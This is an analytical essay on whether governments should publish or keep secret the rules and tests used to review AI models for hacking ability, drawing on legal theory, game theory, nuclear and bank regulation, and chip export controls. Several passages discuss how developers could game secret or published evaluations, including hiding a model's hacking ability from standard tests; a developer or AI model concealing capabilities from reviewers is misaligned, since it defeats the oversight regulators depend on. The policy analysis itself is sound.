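The developer's customers could apply, but officials could not select an applicant for being a customer. Officials would also recheck partners periodically. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that drafting would cost $2.5 million and revisions less than $1 million a year, which is very little compared with the cost of running the evaluations.

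The memo draws on the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which the federal cybersecurity agency CISA set up in 2021 to share threat information with companies. CISA never published clear rules for membership. The collaborative's first members were mostly large cloud, telecoms and security firms, and CISA's advisory committee later told the agency to explain how others could join. This is good evidence that unclear membership rules cause confusion and resentment, but it doesn't show that published criteria would have produced a better group.

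Security capacity and logging are the easiest of the four criteria to check. Weighing public benefit against commercial advantage takes judgment, and two honest officials could rank the same applicants differently. A small water utility could still learn from the criteria that it needs better access controls before it applies. The memo calls for all this to be in place before officials choose partners, but they had been approving names since June. The criteria would therefore have to apply to existing partners too, or those partners would keep their places without having to qualify.

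### Rules for the public and rules for officials

The legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen described the division that these proposals share in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (1984). He separated the instructions in criminal law into conduct rules, which are addressed to the public, such as "do not steal", and decision rules, which tell officials what to do with someone who has stolen.

Dan-Cohen imagined a society in which the public and the officials live in separate soundproof rooms, so that lawmakers can give each group different instructions. Judges there could excuse a man who stole under threat of death. The public would hear only the ban on stealing, so the excuse would not weaken anyone's reason to resist a threat. In real societies, people can learn about the excuse, and some may then give in too easily or invent a threat. Dan-Cohen called the separation "acoustic" and argued that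 actual legal systems achieve some of it, for instance when they state a prohibition plainly and its excuses in vague or technical language.

Applied to the five parts of a release regime, the distinction gives roughly this division:

| Part of the regime | Conduct rule: publish | Decision rule: may stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage threshold | Kinds of hacking ability that bring a model under review, and a public screen | Exact scoring on the classified benchmark |
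| Review clock | Start, maximum length, grounds for extension, default at the end | How reviewers divide their time |
| Tests | What the developer must hand over, and what the tests measure in general | Tasks, scoring code, results that expose a blind spot |
| Early-access list | Who can apply, and the security they need | Names of partners, and their weak points |
| Consequences | Possible outcomes, legal powers, appeals | How serious a safeguard failure must be before officials act |

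Some entries belong partly on both sides. A penalty is an instruction to officials, but it deters only people who know about it, so a government that wants developers to take care has to publish it. The exact limits of tolerance are mainly useful to people who misuse models, which is a reason to keep them secret.

Dan-Cohen's example also differs from the American framework in that his judges keep leniency secret. Someone who obeys the public rule loses nothing by not knowing about the excuse. But a government that keeps severity secret can punish or delay people who did everything the public rule required, as Anthropic could reasonably say happened in June. The theory is therefore a much better argument for hiding some of the government's leniency than for hiding its demands.

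Leniency can do harm even when it is hidden, because officials can grant it to friends. A memo from the Federation of American Scientists notes that developers can't examine the classified tests or check that the NSA applies them consistently across companies. The NSA also both helps to write the benchmark and decides which models exceed it. The memo proposes that federally funded research centres run the tests and report whether a model exceeds the threshold, falls short of it or can't be placed on either side. Centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory already do classified work, and their contracts limit what they may do for private companies. The director of the NSA would still decide, but there would be a written record from outside the agency.

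The memo estimates $30 million to $75 million for the first year. These centres depend on Defense Department funding, so they are more independent of the developers than of the government. They could catch a badly run test but would be less able to expose a politically motivated decision.

### Encryption, nuclear plants and banks

Governments have previously published rules while keeping methods secret. De Mooy's main example is the export of encryption software. The secret key that scrambles a message is a string of bits, and each additional bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. Published American export regulations control software with keys longer than 56 bits for ciphers in which both sides share a key, and longer than 512 bits for RSA, which uses a public and a private key. An engineer can check a design against these limits before writing any code. The government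 classifies what encryption the NSA can break and how.

The regulations also include a default similar to De Mooy's. For many stronger products, an exporter asks the Commerce Department to classify the product and may start shipping to a wide range of customers 30 days later, even without a reply, unless officials have put the request on hold.

In the 1990s the United States allowed easy export of software with 40-bit keys. Publishing that limit gave outsiders reason to suspect that the NSA could read messages protected by such keys. That clue soon became less useful, because in 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke one of these keys in about eight days using idle computers. A published threshold for AI hacking ability could offer a similar clue about what American agencies fear or can already do, but the clue would be vague if the rule named a kind of attack and left out the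 test.

Nuclear security is a closer match, because the rule describes an attack. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires American power plants to be able to repel a "design basis threat", a standard description of potential attackers. The public regulation describes well-trained attackers, willing to die, who may have automatic weapons, explosives, a vehicle bomb and help from an insider. It also includes cyberattacks. The number of attackers and the details of their equipment are in protected documents that a plant's cleared security staff can read. An intruder would need those details to plan an assault larger than the guards are prepared for.

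The outline has been useful to outsiders. When the commission revised the rule in 2007, anyone could see that it didn't require plants to defend against a deliberate aircraft attack. The advocacy group Public Citizen and the state of New York were among those who challenged the omission in court. They lost in 2009, but they could argue their case without knowing how many attackers the secret version assumed. By contrast, outsiders had to learn from leaks that the AI framework excluded open-weight models.

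But the plant operators, who have to meet the standard, know the secret part. Nuclear regulators want a plant to prepare for exactly the attack described, whereas an AI developer that prepares for the exact tasks in a hacking test can make the score meaningless. So the nuclear precedent supports publishing an outline, but it doesn't show that those under review can do without the details.

Bank stress tests are closer to that problem. Each year the Federal Reserve estimates how much money large American banks would lose in a hypothetical recession, and the result helps set how much capital they must hold. For years it kept the full models behind those estimates secret. A bank that had them could look safer without being safer by moving into assets whose losses the models underestimated. The Fed also feared that banks would copy its models, including their mistakes, and stop looking for risks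 on their own.

The rest of the process was largely public even then. Banks knew how large a bank had to be to be tested, the hypothetical unemployment and house prices in that year's scenario, roughly when results would come out and, in more recent years, how the results would affect capital requirements. De Mooy and Londoño want the same split between public rules and secret tests for AI. It worked for about a decade, in the sense that banks took the tests and investors paid attention to the results. But banks complained that they couldn't foresee their own capital requirements, which changed from year to year for reasons they couldn't reconstruct.

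*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, by the economists Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams, examines this tradeoff formally. In its model, a bank chooses whether to make a risky investment, and a regulator then judges it with an imperfect test. If the bank knows the test, it invests whenever it will pass, including in some cases where the investment is bad for society. If it doesn't know the test, it may turn down good investments for fear of failing. Secrecy therefore reduces both gaming and useful investment, and whether it is better than publishing depends on the circumstances. For example, when the regulator can also adjust the pass mark, publishing is better if the regulator is sufficiently uncertain about the bank's characteristics, because a tougher pass mark can then partly substitute for secrecy.

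The Fed has since moved toward openness. In October 2025 it published its models for comment and proposed doing the same with future scenarios and major changes to the models. Board member Michael Barr opposed the proposals, warning that they would weaken the test. In February 2026 the board kept banks' existing stress-based requirements in place until 2027 so it could first consider the comments on the models.

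This counts against citing stress tests as proof that the method of testing must stay secret, but it is weaker evidence that a government should publish a hacking test. The Fed's equations could do harm by helping a bank understate its own risk, but they don't help anyone rob the bank, as the tasks in a hacking benchmark might.

### What a secret test does to a public threshold

The banks' complaint applies to AI too. A government can publish the threshold and still leave developers unsure which side of it their models are on, because only the secret test measures that. Nobody can determine a model's hacking ability from its design the way an encryption exporter can determine a key's length by counting bits.

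Suppose again that a rule covers any model able to break into 60 of 100 test networks. The threshold is public, but the networks are secret. A developer builds 100 networks of its own. It knows from earlier reviews that its own score predicts the official one with a typical error of 8 points, and the errors follow a bell curve, as such errors often do. If its new model scores 40, the chance that the model is covered is under 1 per cent. At 75, the chance is about 97 per cent. At 55, it is roughly one in four, and the developer can't plan a launch with any confidence.

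A public threshold would help developers whose models are far above or below it. Uncertainty about being covered would be worst for newcomers and for developers just below the frontier. A company that had never been through a review might have a typical error of 20 points, so a score of 40 would give it about a one-in-six chance of being covered. If the threshold were secret, the company couldn't estimate even that chance.

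De Mooy's public screen would remove some of the doubt if the government treated it as a safe harbour, promising not to review any model below a certain compute figure or score on an open test. Unless that promise was firm, developers would still be guessing. But developers could also build models to stay under the limits, and a small model with unusual hacking skill might escape review. Lower limits would catch more such models but also send more harmless ones to review.

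A provisional answer on an early version of a model would also help developers. Officials prefer to review nearly finished models, but by then the developer has spent most of the money and the launch date is near, so an earlier answer would be more useful even though it would be less accurate. Reviewers could also release old tasks once they stop using them, so that developers could check their own tests against the official ones. Reviewers would have to choose these tasks carefully, because even old ones might serve a rival as training material.

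None of these remedies works well if the threshold moves. The account leaked to Axios doesn't define "state-of-the-art". If the term means close to the best model in existence, a developer's position changes whenever a competitor improves. Even if that definition were published, a developer would have to know how good its competitors' unreleased models are to apply it.

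## Does announcing a strategy weaken the side that announces it?

In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, a player who has chosen a good strategy can often fix it in advance and let the opponent see it without losing anything. Sometimes the player even gains by doing so. Some kinds of information, though, are safer to hide.

### Leaders and followers

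In 1934 the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described a market in which one firm sets its output before its rival does. Suppose two firms extract the same mineral at no cost, and the price is 12 minus the total number of units they sell. If they choose their output at the same time, each produces 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If one firm can fix its output first, its best choice is 6 units. The rival's best reply is then 3, so the price falls to 3 and the rival earns 9. The first firm earns 18 instead of 16 because the rival knows its output and produces less in response.

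The advantage disappears if the first firm can change its mind. If the rival produces 3 units, the first firm would earn more by cutting back to 4.5, and a rival who expected that would produce more than 3. The advantage also requires the rival to see the first firm's output before choosing its own. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) treats both conditions as essential to a Stackelberg game, in which one player, the leader, makes a commitment it can't take back, and the other, the follower, sees it before responding. In security research, the leader is usually a defender who decides what to protect, and the follower is an attacker who watches before striking.

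### One guard and two sites

An attacker and a defender have more directly opposed interests than two rival firms do. Suppose an owner has two sites and one guard. If the attacker strikes an unguarded site, the owner loses 10 at the first site or 5 at the second. An attack on a guarded site fails. The attacker gains whatever the owner loses, so the game is zero-sum.

If the owner announces that the guard will always be at the first site, the attacker goes to the second and the owner loses 5. If the owner announces "always the second", the loss is 10. The owner can do better with a mixed strategy, which picks each action at random with set odds. If the guard is at the first site with probability p, the owner loses 10(1 − p) on average from an attack there and 5p from an attack on the second site. The two losses are equal when p is 2/3, at 10/3, or about 3.3. Any other odds would make one site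 a better target. The owner could publish these odds, and an attacker who read them still couldn't expect to gain more than 3.3.

Keeping the odds secret wouldn't lower the loss. An attacker who picks the first site one time in three gains 10/3 on average wherever the guard is, without knowing anything about the owner's plans. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of options has a value like this, which each side can guarantee on average whatever the other does. Conitzer concludes that committing to the best odds in such games neither helps nor hurts, except against an opponent who plays badly. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who has promised to pick each option a third of the time can't take advantage of someone who always plays scissors.

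Publishing the day's schedule, however, does hurt the owner. Suppose the owner draws lots each morning and posts the result. The attacker goes to the unguarded site every time, and the owner loses 5 on two days out of three and 10 on the third, an average of 6.7. That is twice the loss when the draw stays secret, and more than the owner would lose by always guarding the first site.

A government could apply the same distinction to its reviews. It might announce that one in five submitted models will get a second, longer round of tests, and choose those models at random. Developers who knew only the odds would have to prepare every model for the longer round, but if they saw the list in advance, they could prepare just the models on it.

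### When the leader gains by committing

In most games, including most dealings between governments and companies, one side's loss is not exactly the other's gain. Conitzer uses a small example to show how valuable commitment can be in such games. The leader chooses a row, the follower chooses a column, and each cell lists the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

| | Follower goes left | Follower goes right |
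|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays top** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Leader plays bottom** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players choose at the same time, the leader plays the top row, since that gives it 1 more than the bottom row whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays the left column, and each gets 1. If the leader can commit to the bottom row, the follower plays the right column and the leader gets 2.

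The leader does better still by committing to a mixed strategy. If it plays top 49 per cent of the time and bottom 51 per cent, the follower still prefers right, because bottom is slightly more likely. The leader's average payoff is then 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. At exactly even odds the follower is indifferent, and the leader gets 2.5 if the follower chooses right.

Suppose the leader is a government and the follower is a developer deciding whether to hand over an unfinished model early (right) or hold it back (left). In the top row the government decides each case as it likes, and in the bottom row it keeps to a rule. Once the government has the model, it would rather decide as it likes, and a developer who foresees that holds the model back. A binding rule would raise the government's payoff from 1 to 2 and leave the developer's at 1. If the government instead commits to even odds of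 using its discretion or keeping to the rule, the developer's average payoff drops to 0.5. So a government that could commit to any odds might choose to keep some discretion, at the developer's expense. This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured these payoffs, but it shows that the case for commitment depends less on attackers than on the people whose cooperation the government wants.

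The example illustrates a general theorem. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* that in any game with two players and a finite number of options, a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the same game with simultaneous moves. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own. The leader can always commit to its equilibrium strategy. The follower's equilibrium reply is still among its best replies, so the leader can get its equilibrium payoff, and another commitment may give it a higher one. When the follower is indifferent between replies, the leader's payoff can fall anywhere in a range, and the theorem compares that range with the range of equilibrium payoffs in the simultaneous game.

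The theorem applies only to a player who commits to the best mixed strategy. A player who announces "I will always play rock" will lose to paper every time. The theorem is also limited to two-player games. Von Stengel and Zamir found that most of their conclusions no longer hold with three or more players.

### Announcing defences

*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) reaches a similar result for counter-terrorism. In its model, a defender divides its resources among several locations and an attacker picks one of them. Even though the defender doesn't know how much the attacker values each location, it generally does better when its allocation is public. It can always announce the allocation it would have chosen in secret, and showing that the most valuable locations are well protected can steer the attacker toward a less damaging attack. If attacking takes resources, the attacker may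 not attack at all.

Steering an attacker can backfire. In the same model, a location can be too secure, because extra protection there can send the attacker to a target whose loss would hurt the defender much more. A defender that had spent its money badly, protecting minor sites and leaving major ones open, might therefore prefer to hide its choices. The American framework could be such a case, since it leaves out open-weight models, according to the account leaked to Axios. If so, the government would have some reason not to publicize the gap, but secrecy wouldn't stop anyone who found it from exploiting it.

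Bier gives other exceptions. An aircraft either has an air marshal or it doesn't, and there are too few marshals for every flight, so the authorities should hide which flights have one, as with the guard's schedule. An attacker may also be unsure which targets are valuable. Computer defenders exploit this with honeypots, worthless machines made to look as if they hold something important. If an attacker wants to hit whatever the defender values most, the defences can reveal what that is. An early-access list might likewise show which organisations officials consider most important to protect.

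Bier assumed that the attacker sees the defences, but in practice a defender often can't tell whether anyone is watching. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, asked whether the defender needs to know this. In their security games, an attacker chooses one target and a defender covers some targets with guards, dogs or patrols. Covering a target helps the defender and hurts the attacker, but the two can value targets differently, so the game need not be zero-sum.

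A defender's best strategy to commit to is provably also an equilibrium strategy against an attacker who isn't watching, as long as any guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group. A defender that meets this condition can assign its guards with the same odds whether or not the attacker is watching. Los Angeles airport used a program based on this kind of game-theory model to schedule its checkpoints and dog patrols. It meets the condition because each unit covers one place at a time.

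Air marshals have to fly complete round trips, so they can't cover just one flight of a pair. The paper gives an example with four targets and a single guard, who must cover either the first two together or the last two together. The attacker has no interest in the last two. The defender prefers an attack on the first target, where it gets at least 9, to one on the second, where it gets −2 at best. If the attacker can observe the defender's strategy, the defender covers each pair half the time. This makes the first target just attractive enough for the attacker to choose it, and the defender gets 9.5. If the attacker can't observe the strategy, the defender has no reason to cover the last pair, so it always covers the first pair. The attacker then prefers the second target, and the defender gets −2.

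In Korzhyk and colleagues' simulations, the two strategies seldom differed when schedules were restricted in this way, but they differed much more often when the attacker could hit several targets at once. This seriously limits how far the result applies to AI, because someone with a model that finds software flaws can try it on thousands of organisations in the same week.

### Defenders with private information

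In most of the results so far, the attacker already knows the defender's circumstances, except for where the guards are. Real defenders also know things about themselves that attackers don't, such as how well their equipment works. The political scientist Robert Powell studied a defender that alone knew which of its targets were vulnerable. In one equilibrium, the defender ignored that knowledge when dividing its resources, so that attackers couldn't identify the weak targets by looking for the well-guarded ones.

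Zhuang and Bier found that the value of disclosure depends on whether the defender has private information. In a 2007 model with no private information, truthful disclosure was never worse for the defender than secrecy. When they added private information for the defender in *Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium* (Zhuang and Bier, 2011), secrecy or deception could be better than truthful disclosure.

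*Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2010) extends this to repeated encounters. The attacker doesn't know which of two types the defender is. In each period, the defender pays for either short-lived protection, such as police patrols, or lasting improvements, then tells the truth about its choice, lies or stays silent. Some defenders do better by lying or staying silent, even when telling the truth costs no more, because they pass for a type that is less attractive to attack.

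Secrecy or deception could help the defender for only one period if the attacker saw that period's defences at the start of the next, because the attacker could then compare them with the announcement and work out the defender's type. Deception could last longer if the defences stayed hidden. AI release rules are also applied repeatedly, and a blind spot in the tests may stay hidden until a model that passed them goes on sale and someone uses it for something the reviewers missed.

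#### Plain-clothes police

*Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games* (Guo, An and colleagues, 2017) is the closest comparison of secrecy with commitment. It examines why real security forces hide so much when theory favors commitment. In its model, the defender has a varying number of units and can disguise some of them, as police do with plain clothes or unmarked cars. It can show fewer units than it has but can't pretend to have more.

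In one example, a police station protects three districts. An unopposed attack costs it 12 in districts A and B and 2 in district C, and the game is zero-sum. The station has one patrol unit on half of all days and two on the rest. If it reveals the number and commits to its best patrol odds, then on a one-unit day it covers A and B half the time each and loses 6 on average. On a two-unit day it covers A and B seven-eighths of the time each and C a quarter of the time, and loses 1.5 on average.

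Now suppose the police always disguise the second unit. The attacker sees one unit every day and can't tell whether there is another. Attacking A or B is still the best choice, with an average gain of 3. On a two-unit day the police cover both A and B, so the attack fails and they lose nothing. On a one-unit day they lose 6. Secrecy therefore reduces their loss by 1.5 on two-unit days and makes no difference on one-unit days.

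This advantage of secrecy comes from hiding the number of units, and the police could publish their policy without losing any of it. Suppose they announced, "We always show one unit. When we have only one, it goes to A or B at random, and when we have two, they cover both." An attacker who read this would still not know whether today was a strong day, and could still gain no more than 3 on average. If the police also disclosed how many units they had each day, they would lose 3.75 on average. The announced policy therefore does as well as the secret one, provided the second unit stays in plain clothes and the police keep to the policy on weak days, when they might be tempted to do something else.

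Guo and colleagues then changed one number, making the capture of an attacker in district C worth 8 to the police instead of 0, so the game was no longer zero-sum. On a two-unit day, the police now did better with commitment, because they could lead the attacker to C and gain 0.5 on average, while secrecy still gave them 0.

They proved that in zero-sum games of this kind, secrecy is at least as good for the defender as revealing the number of units and committing to a strategy, however many units the defender has. In games that aren't zero-sum, when the possible numbers of units are close together, there can be an equilibrium in which secrecy is no better for the defender than commitment, and may be much worse. They also ran simulations with 20 targets and between one and eight units, and varied how closely the two sides' interests were opposed on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (zero-sum).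 Secrecy did better than commitment only above about 0.93, where the two sides were almost perfectly opposed. They think many security problems are like that, which would explain the use of plainclothes officers.

Secrecy also has an advantage when a government misjudges its opponents. Nikoofal and Zhuang (2015) compared open and hidden defences in a model where the terrorist may value targets differently from what the government believes. An open defence relies on the government's guess, and if the guess is wrong, the government can overspend on the most valuable targets or leave undefended the lesser ones that the attacker would be content with. A hidden defence covers all the targets and so depends less on guessing right. Officials who aren't sure what criminals want from a new model are in much the same position. But this, too, is a reason to hide where the defences are, and has little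 bearing on whether to hide the procedure for deciding on them.

### Commitments that outsiders can only partly see

The compromise that most critics want, public rules with secret tests, would let outsiders see only part of what the government does. Conitzer's *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) deals with leaders in that position. A defender acts every day and can build a reputation for the part of its behaviour that others can observe, but not for the rest. In one of the paper's examples the leader has four options:

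| Leader's option | Follower goes left | Follower goes right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| 2 | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 4 | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

If outsiders see nothing, the leader plays option 1, which is best for it whatever the follower does. The follower goes right, and the leader gets a payoff of 2. If outsiders see everything, the leader can commit to an even split between options 1 and 2. This leads the follower to go left, and the leader gets 6.5.

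Now suppose that outsiders can tell options 1 and 2 apart from options 3 and 4, but can't tell 1 from 2 or 3 from 4. Nobody will believe that the leader ever plays option 2, because it could play option 1 unnoticed and get a higher payoff. To win the follower over at least some of the time, the leader has to use option 4, which it likes much less. It does best by playing options 1 and 4 half the time each, while the follower plays left and right half the time each. The leader's payoff is then 3.5, which is more than it gets when outsiders see nothing but much less than when they see everything.

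A government with public rules and secret tests could build a reputation for meeting its deadlines, since developers can check the dates. It would find it harder to build a reputation for scoring the tests honestly. Even when there are good reasons for keeping the tests secret, developers will have less trust in any promise that depends on the scoring. The independent research centres that the Federation of American Scientists wants to involve could increase that trust without revealing the test tasks to attackers.

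A related problem is that the follower may misread the leader's move. In 1995 the economist Kyle Bagwell showed that even a small chance of this can destroy the advantage of moving first. In the two-by-two game, suppose the follower reads the leader's row correctly 99 per cent of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader has committed to bottom, it will treat any sighting of "top" as an error and still go right. The leader can then switch to top and collect 3. A follower who realises this won't trust the commitment, so each side gets a payoff of 1 again.

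Bagwell's result rules out the leader's advantage only in equilibria where neither player randomizes. Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens showed in 1997 that an equilibrium with some randomizing can preserve most of that advantage. In this example, the leader would play bottom 99 per cent of the time, and the follower, on seeing "top", would go left about half the time. The leader would get about 1.99, almost as much as with perfect observation. But the players have to coordinate on that equilibrium, and giving the follower a text it can check is much simpler. Most outsiders know the American framework only from anonymous accounts of meetings, which are a poor basis for trusting a commitment.

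Even a clear announcement may not bind the side that makes it. If the leader in the two-by-two game says it will play bottom, the follower knows that the leader would gain 1 by playing top instead, and ignores the statement. The June order's disclaimer about licensing didn't prevent the withdrawals ten days later, so developers would have good reason to ask what stops officials from doing the same under a published framework. A statute and a right of appeal would be a partial answer. A long record of keeping to the rules would also help, but it would take time to build with a few dozen reviews a year.

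### Ambiguity as a deterrent

Strategists have valued uncertainty for deterring attacks as well as for making them harder to plan. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the best-known version of this argument in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where he discussed "the threat that leaves something to chance". A nuclear power can't easily persuade a rival that it would start an all-out war over a minor provocation, because the war would be ruinous for both. But it can create some risk of a war neither side wants, for example by moving troops into a place where fighting could escalate.

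Even a small risk of war can deter a rival. Suppose it would gain 10 from a provocation that passed without incident and lose 100 from one that led to war. On average, it would lose by going ahead if the chance of war were above one in eleven. But the risk can deter the rival only if the rival knows about it. Schelling's threat leaves the outcome to chance but makes the danger clear, so it is more like the guard's published odds than a secret policy.

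*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008), by Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström, examines ambiguity that does depend on hiding something. A small country may or may not have weapons of mass destruction, and it can refuse to let inspectors in. A larger power must then decide whether to attack without knowing if the country is armed. The doubt can protect an unarmed country, so it partly replaces the weapons and can reduce the incentive to build them. Iraq before the 2003 invasion shows how such a policy can fail. Like the disguised police unit, the small country is hiding what it has. Similarly, a government that wanted attackers to believe its AI tests caught more than they did could keep the tests' weaknesses secret and still publish the rules for using the tests.

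Ambiguity is more directly relevant to an adversary who stays just below a declared line. Suppose an adversary can choose how much harm to do, on a scale from 0 to 100. Its gain is proportional to the harm if the government does not respond, and zero if it does. If officials declare that they will respond at 60, the adversary stops at 59. If the chance of a response instead rises steadily from zero at 40 to certainty at 80, the added risk beyond 40 outweighs the added gain, so the adversary stops at 40. There it gets 40 for certain, whereas at 59 it would have just over a one-half chance of getting 59, or about 31 on average.

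A declared line at 40 would stop an adversary at about the same place as a blurred one, but officials would have to respond every time someone reached 41, and they might not be willing to. With a blurred line, they would have to respond only some of the time. They could also publish the odds of a response, since an adversary who knew them would still stop at 40.

Blurring a line has a drawback when harmless people are near it, because someone with a legitimate reason to be at 50 would face a one-in-four chance of a response. The United States accepts a similar drawback over Taiwan, where for decades it has declined to say definitely whether it would fight to defend the island. That uncertainty is meant to discourage Beijing from invading and Taipei from declaring independence. Washington wants to restrain both governments, but with AI models it wants to restrain only those who would misuse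 them, and uncertainty about a release rule also restrains developers and defenders whose work it would like to encourage.

Clear lines also have drawbacks. In January 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson described an American defence perimeter in the Pacific that left out South Korea, and North Korea invaded in June. Critics blamed the speech for inviting the attack, although many historians doubt it had much influence on the decision to invade.

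### Which assumptions a release regime meets

These theories are about guards, patrols and weapons, so applying them to AI model releases is an inference, and some of their assumptions fit that case badly.

| Assumption behind the case for announcing | How a release regime compares |
|---|---|
| There are two players | The same rules face attackers, developers, defenders and allied governments |
| The follower can see the commitment | True of published rules; most outsiders know the American framework only from leaks |
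| The leader is bound by it | Partly true under a statute, much less so under a framework that officials can rewrite |
| The attacker chooses one target | Someone with a capable model can attack many organisations at once |
| The leader has nothing else to hide | Reviewers know which flaws are unpatched and what their tests miss |
| The leader has chosen its strategy well | Doubtful for a framework that leaves out open-weight models |

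Given these mismatches, the theorems don't prove that a government should publish its release rules. They are more useful against the claim that an adversary always gains when a government announces its plans. Even in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a defender can publish well-chosen odds without doing any worse. The police example suggests that it can often publish its policy too, if it hides the facts the policy applies to. For AI releases, those facts would include the test tasks, the names of early users and unfixed flaws.

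The weakest point in the case for publishing is that most release rules don't involve any randomness. A developer can plan around a fixed threshold, just as an attacker can plan around the promise to guard only the first site. One remedy is to keep the threshold secret. Another is to publish it and add random checks on models below it, disclosing the odds of a check but not which models will be checked.

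Suppose hiding a model's hacking ability from the standard tests would save a developer $10 million if it went undetected, but cost it $60 million in penalties and delay if a deeper check exposed it. Hiding the ability would lose money on average once the chance of exposure rose above one in seven. If the deeper check finds a hidden ability half the time, officials would have to check more than two models in seven. They could announce that rate in advance, but they would need the legal power to impose the penalty, which the voluntary American framework doesn't clearly give them.

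## What adversaries did with rules that were published

Some security rules have been public long enough to show what adversaries do with them. Since 2022, the United States has published limits on the AI chips that companies may sell to China. For more than two decades, software companies and researchers have followed public timetables for fixing and revealing flaws. Chinese buyers, and the American company that most wanted to sell to them, made full use of the chip limits. Attackers seem to have used the timetables less than the technical details released under them.

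### Chips designed to the threshold

The first chip limits were private. In late August 2022 the Commerce Department sent notices to the chip designers Nvidia and AMD, according to a client alert from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). Nvidia disclosed that $400 million of expected quarterly sales to China was at risk (Fortune, 2023). The department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), then issued a public rule on 7 October.

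The rule set two limits, and a chip had to reach both before an exporter needed a licence to sell it to China. The first was a total processing performance, or TPP, of 4,800. TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 4,992, just over the limit. The second limit was on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, which matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. BIS set it at 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the A100's speed.

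Nvidia responded with the A800, an A100 with its link slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. According to Tech Monitor, the company said the A800 met the government's "clear test" and nobody could program it to exceed the limit. In March 2023, Nvidia slowed the link on its newer H100 in the same way and called the result the H800. DatacenterDynamics named Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as users.

| Nvidia chip | Computing performance (TPP) | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Limit it stayed under |
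|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | None, restricted from 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Link speed, 2022 rule |
| H800 | About 15,800 | About 300 | Link speed, 2022 rule |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Computing performance, 2023 rule |

The industry research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that hundreds of thousands of A800s and H800s were shipped to China. According to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, BIS came to believe that such chips were "nearly comparable" for training AI models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek later demonstrated this, reporting that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

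In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed limit, which immediately brought the A800 and H800 under the rule because both exceeded 4,800 TPP. BIS could have stopped both chips a year earlier by using only the TPP limit, which it had already published. Its mistake was to exempt any chip that was under either limit, and keeping the limits secret would not have fixed that.

The revised rule also restricted less powerful chips with high performance for their size, since a buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. BIS described the density limit as a way to "preempt future workarounds", and required exporters to notify it before selling certain chips just below the main limits. *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that a chip with a TPP of 1,600 came under the strictest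 controls if its density was 5.92 or more. One of the less strict bands began at 2,400 TPP.

Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had meanwhile tried to deter such designs. In December 2023 she said that if a company redesigned a chip around a "particular cut line", "I'm going to control it the very next day", as CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* reports. This implied that the published limit might not be the real one. But Nvidia sold the H20 for more than a year before officials told it, in April 2025, that it needed a licence. The government relented that July, and in December President Trump agreed to sales of the much stronger H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. Vagueness about the limit can't deter companies much when the government takes sixteen months to act and then changes its mind.

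### Stocking up during the notice period

Buyers can also use a published rule to find out how long they have to buy before it takes effect. Exporters had complained that the October 2022 rule took effect too quickly and asked for longer notice. BIS (2023) agreed that this would reduce confusion and help companies comply, but wrote that a six-month delay would also have let Chinese companies acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. It gave 30 days' notice for most of the 2023 revision, which took effect on 17 November. Nvidia got less than a week, because officials told it on 23 October that the limits applied immediately to its most powerful data-centre chips.

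Sales by ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing chip patterns, give some idea of the scale for equipment. The Netherlands published a licensing rule for some of these machines at the end of June 2023. It took effect in September, but ASML could still ship some orders until the end of the year. China's share of the company's machine sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third. ASML said it was mostly filling old orders while other customers postponed theirs, so the deadline probably explains only part of the rise.

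Reports about high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor fast enough to keep it busy, are more direct. The Jakarta Post (2024) reported in August that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies had been buying more of it since early that year because they expected American limits. One unnamed source said China accounted for about 30 per cent of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of the year.

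BIS published the limits on 2 December 2024 and gave exporters until the end of the month to comply. In the month before the restrictions took effect, Chinese companies reportedly bought 7 million of Samsung's memory chips, probably worth over $1 billion, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*. Wccftech, a hardware news site, says Samsung reportedly shipped 11.4 million to China in total. If both figures count the same product, about 60% of those shipments came in the last month. Huawei has relied on the stockpile since then, and memory now limits how many AI chips it can make.

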